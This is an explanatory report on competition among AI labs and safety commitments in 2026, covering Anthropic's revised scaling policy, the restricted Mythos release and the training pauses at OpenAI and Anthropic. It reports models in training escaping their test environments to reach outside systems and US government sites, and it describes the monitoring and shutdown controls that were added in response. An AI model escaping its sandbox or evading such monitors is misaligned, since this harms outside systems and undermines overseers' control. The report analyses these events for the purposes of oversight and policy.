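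The players could also see what their rival had done, whereas a lab usually sees only that a rival has launched, not whether it skipped any tests. It may therefore rush because it wrongly believes its rival did. Safe behaviour is even harder to copy, because outsiders can't easily tell eight extra weeks of testing from an ordinary delay. If the players' habit of answering Safe with Safe carries over to companies at all, companies have a reason to make their precautions visible.

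The experiment cannot show how much risk-taking competition causes, because every player had a rival. People playing alone might also have chosen Unsafe often, since it paid more in every round. To find out, the researchers would need a group with the same payoffs and risks but no rival. The results are reasonable evidence that people in a two-person race respond to each other's risk-taking, though the strength of the response is uncertain.

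### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which the researchers defined as a race among AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions, and about a 7% chance if they took practical, cost-effective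 ones.

These figures are based on expert opinion, not on observations of how companies behaved. Experts may also have had different events in mind, because a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. Competition is also hard to separate from the other risks. If a lab rushes out a model and a criminal uses it for a cyberattack, the harm belongs under both headings.

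The panel may lean towards pessimism. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew well, and 68 of them claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Only nine panellists said they worked for a frontier AI company, so few had seen a launch decision there from the inside. The two studies are also not fully independent, since Han also co-authored the Delphi study.

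The research team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors while everyone shares the benefit. It calls for enforced rules. One expert on the panel thought that developers could ease the race themselves with a little coordination, for example through a jointly owned insurance company that set minimum standards. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to inspect their safety work before a launch.

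## Anthropic's revised safety policy and the model it held back

Anthropic presents itself as the cautious frontier lab, but in 2026 it made two decisions that seem to conflict. In February it dropped a promise to stop developing models if it could not make them safe enough, because its rivals might continue. Six weeks later it withheld its strongest model from the public, although its policy did not require this.

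Anthropic had held a model back before. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that waiting was commercially very expensive and probably gave away the lead in consumer AI. Nobody can check that estimate, since an earlier Claude might not have caught on as ChatGPT did. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent a race, which OpenAI started a few months later by releasing ChatGPT.

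### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, it was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have followed. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025, includes security measures against thieves other than governments and filters that block help with biological weapons.

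Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic could use temporary measures, such as blocking some answers, if these gave the same assurance. Otherwise it had to replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest steps only rarely.

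A footnote weakened all this by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had reserved this exception in 2023 for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading for a global catastrophe, but broadened it in the policy's second version, in October 2024.

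### What now depends on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready in time | Restrict or withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable ones | Delay "highly capable" models, but only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all competitors with such models have strong safeguards |
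| A model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Governments might try to steal the most capable models | Security strong enough to stop them | Such security is a recommendation for the industry |
| A model could do the job of a junior Anthropic researcher | Show that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptably low | Threshold removed; a similar argument is a recommendation at a higher threshold |
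| A close rival is careless | May lower the required safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic reports to the public | Summaries of tests and safeguards at release | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

A "highly capable" model is one that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic also promised to try to match any better safeguard a rival had if it could do so at a similar cost, but it did not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

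The new policy requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence of its competitors' safeguards. It therefore has no duty to wait when several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Under the old policy, its duties stayed in force even if it was unsure about its rivals.

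Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current at the start of December, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

Version 3.0 did add an approval requirement for launches that Anthropic goes ahead with largely because other companies' models already pose the same danger. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report. In these cases, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve it too. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

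### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused alone, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. In this account, as in the two-lab examples, a lab that waits alone does worst.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the revision. Its tests had produced ambiguous results. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The ambiguity made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act, and the US government was prioritizing competitiveness.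 Anthropic also said that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, citing the research institute RAND, which describes its strictest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund report another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a costly pause. A promise to pause can therefore make a company's risk assessments less honest.

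These are serious arguments, but Anthropic weakened the promise in advance. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals overtook it, had "not yet arisen". Changing a rule before it applies has some merit, since people may suspect a company that changes it during a launch of doing so to sell the product. But Amodei later said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models that same February, so the rule might have applied fairly soon.

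Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The footnote had always given Anthropic a way out of the commitment, but as Williams and Freund observe, the company let people believe it was binding.

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They became more favourable on closer study, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They think openly dropping the promise was better than the company's other options, which were to pause and fall behind or to keep the promise and use the footnote. But they argue that Anthropic could have promised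 more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models.

They also warn that Anthropic largely grades its own work. The first results are mixed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards and compared it with the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. That is progress on a difficult problem, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the result. In April, it had let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, however, it loosened its rule on internal scrutiny, and now only has to show the complete reports to 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

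Anthropic covers its duties under California's SB 53 in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, objected that the framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding about models a company uses internally. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

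### OpenAI's and Google's clauses

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause still drew criticism, Fortune reported at the time.

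OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in two ways. It applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to build one. OpenAI also set a minimum level for its own safeguards, while Anthropic required only that its own addition to the risk be small. Google DeepMind's wording is looser than either. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, so it would not have to wait for a rival to do anything dangerous.

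### If every company has such a clause

Suppose four labs all score 80 for their safeguards on a scale from 0 to 100. As long as they stay there, clauses like OpenAI's have no effect. Then a fifth lab releases a dangerous model with safeguards of only 40. If each of the other four may go down to one point above the weakest rival, all of them can drop to 41, giving up almost half of their protection because one company was careless.

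OpenAI's floor stops the fall at 41, but a test based on each lab's own small addition to the risk has no such floor. If four labs relax their safeguards in turn, each on the accurate grounds that it adds only 5% to the total risk, the total still rises by about 22% (1.05 to the fourth power is 1.216).

Misjudging a rival can have the same effect even if no company is careless. Suppose two labs' safeguards both score 80, but each lab underestimates the other's score by 10 points. Whenever a lab sees a gap of at least 10, it lowers its own safeguards to 2 points above its estimate of the other's. The first lab thinks its rival is at 70 and drops to 72. The second sees that as 62 and drops to 64. The first then drops to 56 and the second to 48. Both believe throughout that they are the more careful company. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first would prevent this if OpenAI could inspect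 a rival's safeguards, but it usually can't.

Anthropic's newer rule requires it to match its competitors' safeguards only if all the developers of highly capable models have strong ones. If there are four such developers, and each independently has a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, all four will have them only about 66% of the time. In the remaining cases, at least one has weak safeguards, so the requirement doesn't apply. If every lab adopted this rule, strong safeguards could persist across the industry because each lab would have to keep up with the others, but weak safeguards could persist just as easily because no lab would have to improve first.

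Removing the clauses would not solve the problem, because these frameworks are voluntary and a company can rewrite its own at any time. A clause that forces a company to announce the change is better than a quiet revision because it gives outsiders a chance to object. The weakness of such clauses is that each company judges its rivals' safety for itself. An inspector that all of them trusted could prevent the spiral of mistakes, though it could not make the careless fifth lab improve.

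### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic warned that the model might enable cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

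The partners included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. According to mythos.one, a website about the model, more than 40 other organisations took part and Anthropic supplied $100 million in usage credits. Amazon's cloud service gave priority to companies and volunteer maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

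The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to do any of this. Version 2.2 had listed cyberattacks as a danger to study, with no fixed threshold, and mentioned phased release as something to consider. Version 3.0 no longer covered the subject. Anthropic therefore held back a model over a risk outside its formal rules, just after relaxing those rules. Rivals and the public can't plan around this kind of caution, because it depends on the company's judgement each time.

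Critics suspected other motives, including publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell is effective advertising. Trent (2026) later described existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, an essay about the company's warnings in general. Anthropic did get attention, but there was also evidence that the model was dangerous. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) cited these flaws when he called the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

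Sceptics also suspected that Anthropic lacked the chips to offer such a large model to everyone. The reported price of $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $125 per million written gives this some support, though mythos.one lists these figures as unconfirmed. A chip shortage may well have made waiting easier. But it would be a reason to ration the model by price or quantity, and Anthropic chose customers by what they would use it for. Anthropic also gave the model to Google, a direct competitor, which counts against a purely commercial motive.

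OpenAI responded within a week. On 14 April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model for defensive security work. Like Anthropic, it limited access, giving the model only to users it had vetted. It may not have taken this approach from Anthropic, because it had already done something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

### How a related model reached the public

Anthropic said from the start that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone but eventually wanted users to have models of the same class, according to a quotation published by WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, passes risky requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, for trusted partners, has fewer safeguards in some areas. In September,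 Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations in the United States, including vetted security specialists and some life-science researchers, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

This arrangement fits Anthropic's stated reason better than it fits a chip shortage or a desire for publicity. Anthropic would have had no need to keep the less restricted version from most customers after June if it had only been waiting for chips, and it could have ended the restriction after a week or two if it had only wanted publicity.

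Anthropic had models of this class in February but made them generally available only in June, when stronger safeguards were ready. In October, Amodei said that by waiting, the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). The loss of a technical lead is plausible, but the commercial damage was limited. Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI among business customers that spring, while the public had no access to Mythos, though it might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale. The company could wait because the models it was already selling were strong.

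The restriction on Mythos gave defenders a useful but temporary advantage. Organisations in Project Glasswing had about six months to find and repair software flaws before a rival model came close to Mythos at exploiting them. By October, Anthropic was reporting that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had nearly matched it. Without the restriction, attackers could have used Mythos from the first day.

### The race to the top

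Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and using market pressure to make rivals adopt it, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He believes customers and the press can have a similar effect.

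If he is right, competitive pressure can improve safety, because a lab that fears losing researchers to a more careful rival has a selfish reason to become more careful. The same fear can also make a lab hurry when its models fall behind, so the effect on safety depends on whether researchers care more about careful practices or about working on the strongest model.

The best evidence for the strategy is the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish them. Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, because it took the basic design from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and companies had also made promises to governments, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. CA23, an anonymous writer who is otherwise critical of Anthropic,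 also thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026).

The clauses about rivals count against the strategy, or at least show its limits. Anthropic broadened its footnote in October 2024, Google added its wording in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. The dates don't prove copying, since all three companies faced the same problem. But a rival can copy an exception as easily as a safeguard, and the exception is less of a burden. This is why Williams and Freund worry about how other companies will use the 2026 revision.

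Mythos gives the strategy more support. OpenAI limited access to its own security model a week after Anthropic's announcement, and in November Google gave defenders a two-week head start with Gemini 4 Carbon. Restricting access at first is becoming normal for models that are good at hacking. Anthropic's example may have encouraged this, though each company also had its own reasons to avoid supplying the tool for a major attack.

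Amodei admits that leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also makes the whole field move faster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that a company building dangerous technology because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to change those circumstances. Amodei could reply that Anthropic has tried to change them. It supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and it paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

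More seriously, the strategy can justify opposite decisions. Anthropic can hold back Mythos to set an example, and it can drop a promise to pause so that it stays far enough ahead for its example to matter. Testing the argument would require knowing how much of its lead Anthropic is willing to give up. Amodei partly answers this in a footnote to his essay, where he says that a company that is not in front can still pull others upwards, but less powerfully. If so, falling somewhat behind would not end Anthropic's influence, and the case for dropping the promise is weaker than the company suggested in February.

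Under the policy, if Anthropic is ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can show that the danger is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. CA23 predicts that this lead will be less than a month. If so, the commitment to delay would end before Anthropic could fix a safety problem that took eight weeks.

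## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models. Anthropic stopped some training in the summer, and in November it put off building its next generation of models until January. These unilateral decisions slowed work on future models much more than the sale of finished ones. For example, OpenAI launched more than twenty products two days before its second pause ended.

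Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which models in testing or training got past their restrictions and reached outside systems.

### What stopped and what continued

| Pause | Announced | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in the summer | 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | About 1 September | Some training of unreleased models | Sale of existing models |
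| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 25 September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Product launches |
| Anthropic, November to January or later | 30 November | Pretraining of the next generation | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI stopped work in stages over the summer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the Hugging Face break-in in July, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

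On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many jobs involving Astra, an unreleased model that the company had decided on 7 August might deserve a "critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Altman said at the time that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

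Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Several weeks before the start of September is about mid-August, so Anthropic was probably pausing, or about to pause, when it said it didn't need to. Evidently a lab can stop training for weeks without outsiders noticing. In game B of the two-lab example, restraint helps only if the rival can see it, and OpenAI could not have seen this pause until Anthropic announced it.

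OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the company's second pause from 20 September to 1 October. At first, OpenAI stopped only the training run in which the incident had happened. It later extended the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the wider decision on Friday 25 September. If that is right, the full pause lasted about six days, not eleven. OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

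Anthropic's November delay was different because no incident had prompted it. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation, so it had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He could postpone it again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026).

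### Why a training pause need not delay a product

Labs start training a model months before they can sell it. If pretraining takes three months, and reinforcement learning and safety tests take another three, a model started in mid-November would be ready in mid-May, and one started six weeks later at the end of June. Customers wouldn't notice the delay before May, because the lab could keep releasing models it had already pretrained.

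Press coverage blurred this distinction. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release, but the article describes a delay in training. The confusion is understandable because Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this pause will last until the company has better misuse classifiers, the filters that recognise dangerous requests, and that some launches have already slipped. The release pause affects customers directly, though it allows a limited release like that of Mythos Preview.

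OpenAI paused training but continued to launch products. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, at most five weeks after OpenAI had decided that the model might be critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use led OpenAI to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. The summer pause may have delayed Astra's launch, but by weeks at most.

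During the second pause, OpenAI launched Dots, which ran on GPT-6 Astra and worked in other companies' apps, so the ban on tool use evidently didn't apply to products. OpenAI did postpone GPT-6.1 Astra that week, but reportedly because of the model's behaviour rather than the pause. Someone who knew only that OpenAI had "paused" would have misunderstood what its customers could buy.

### OpenAI's safety cases and reviews

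Besides pausing work, OpenAI changed its procedures. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected behaviour can appear at each level of ability.

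A safety case has to list the assumptions it relies on. OpenAI's case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, the argument for continuing no longer held, and OpenAI stopped the run. The safety case did not prevent the incident, but it gave staff a reason to stop regardless of how much harm had occurred.

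OpenAI now distinguishes three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. During research, it keeps the model in a closed environment. It requires a review before staff can use the model and another before customers can. During staff use, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. At release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

The earlier review could make it easier to object. GPT-4o's testers were arguing against a fixed launch date, and a reviewer who objects before staff start using a model is less likely to face a fixed date. But OpenAI still decides whether its own model has passed. Outsiders can read the rules and any system card, but they would learn of a failed review only if OpenAI or an employee disclosed it.

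### Who can halt a training run

The August statement gave certain employees a clear duty to stop work. When its monitoring detects worrying activity, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The teams therefore need evidence to continue, which reverses the usual burden of proof. GPT-4o's testers had no comparable power over its launch, and the new rule doesn't give them that power because it applies to training and testing.

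By November OpenAI could act faster. A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and monitoring stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to notice a problem and debate what to do, so a faster switch saves little time if those steps take an hour.

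Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes the closed environment and how the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of it. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart the same day. By OpenAI's dates, training had resumed three weeks earlier, so outside specialists could examine its account of the repairs only after the company had begun relying on them. Google's and xAI's late model cards had delayed outside review in the same way.

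Anthropic built a tool that scans a model's actions during a task. If the model appears to be trying to escape or exploit a test environment, the tool blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators and 14-day wait

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside specialists with access like an employee's. He wrote that they had begun work by the end of November. In earlier years, OpenAI's testers mostly saw a model when the company gave it to them. An embedded evaluator could also see the work done between those handovers, including which tests a team planned but dropped. That would provide evidence that is missing for most of the launches people suspect were rushed.

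Employee-like access doesn't let an evaluator stop a launch. Most employees can't do that either, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still normally approve Anthropic's Risk Reports. An evaluator's influence therefore depends on being free to publish what Anthropic would rather keep private.

Under Anthropic's other new rule, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at improving future models. Staff can study the model during that time. The wait addresses something that was already happening, since Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

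The wait probably slows work only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a job takes twelve days with the old model and ten with the new one. During a 14-day wait, staff using the old model finish work that would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days. Amodei called the wait an experiment that might grow longer, and acknowledged that it was far shorter than the 60 days or more he wanted the law to require.

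The wait restricts Anthropic's own research. It does not delay a launch either, so the company could in principle sell a model to customers while its researchers were still waiting to use it. Outsiders can't tell from a product whether Anthropic kept to the rule, but embedded evaluators might be able to if they can see which model each research team is using.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. If monitored jobs used 30% of the company's research chips, monitoring would use another 6% of them. OpenAI says it will not pass this on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This is a real sacrifice for a company that was turning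 away subscribers for lack of chips, and it is ongoing, unlike a two-week pause.

Altman and Brockman later said that pausing had hurt the company competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of their post. That harm is hard to see in OpenAI's results. Its annualized revenue was flat in October and November, but its products stayed on sale throughout, and any effect of a training pause on sales would come later.

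Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. But OpenAI's two pauses add up to as much as 25 days, and a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about as much as Anthropic was now proposing. Anthropic may therefore lose less than six weeks to its closest rival.

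Moving staff could set Anthropic back more than the training pause itself. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that build models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The transfers have no end date, and a team that loses some of its best people will work more slowly even after pretraining starts in January.

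Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after the announcement. Investors may have thought a serious accident would do more damage than a late model, or believed that six weeks would make little difference. The shares had been trading for only eleven days, and rumours about Anthropic and encryption had circulated over the weekend, so one morning's price is weak evidence. Still, the rise is one encouraging example for companies that worry about how shareholders will react if they slow down.

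In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was less impressed by Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The summer pauses at both companies were partly forced, since a lab whose models have just broken out of its test environment needs to repair that environment whatever its rivals are doing. The November delay is better evidence of restraint because Anthropic could have started on time.

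### Whether rivals slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer, but the dates don't show that one company's pause encouraged the other's. Each had its own incidents to deal with. In September, Nolan described them as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a better model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the changes were a good first step but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

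Google is not known to have paused, and its releases came faster. The testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The first of the four came out just as OpenAI's second pause was ending. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before Amodei asked for a limit on AI that improves AI.

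Google's four releases that autumn don't prove that it took advantage of its rivals' pauses. It must have started building those models well before October, just as OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September. Because companies finish models months before releasing them, Google might still have released four even if it had stopped training in August. If Anthropic's delay lets Google get ahead, the evidence will appear in 2027.

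The timing suggests that a company can pause training briefly without losing its position. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused in the summer, but Artificial Analysis still ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Gemini 4 Neon, which came third. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about seven weeks of ending its second pause.

### Dismissals, resignations and the outside check

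Outsiders can't easily confirm even that a pause took place. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A third replied that someone inside would expose such a public deception. That is a reasonable answer if employees feel free to speak, but events at OpenAI that autumn gave people reason to doubt that they do.

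On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that all three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that had examined the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

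Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company has legitimate secrets, including details of its security, and it may be entitled to dismiss someone who reveals them. But the three also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, it did damage even if the dismissals were justified. OpenAI's new rules rely on employees to stop a training run when they are unsure, and an employee who fears for their job may be quicker to call an alert a false alarm.

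David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Outsiders learn what OpenAI tested from the reports Robinson worked on, so his criticism deserves more weight than a general complaint about the company.

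Anthropic also lost staff over safety. Jacob Coxon resigned in September, and several prominent safety researchers broke with the company during the autumn. Some argued that Anthropic had pushed the whole industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted to ban AI from building its own successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

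These critics objected to what Anthropic was building, and a later launch date would not have satisfied them. A 14-day wait falls far short of the ban the protesters wanted. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and he thinks safe development is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was not possible.

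## Attempts to slow down together: the White House Accord and its alternatives

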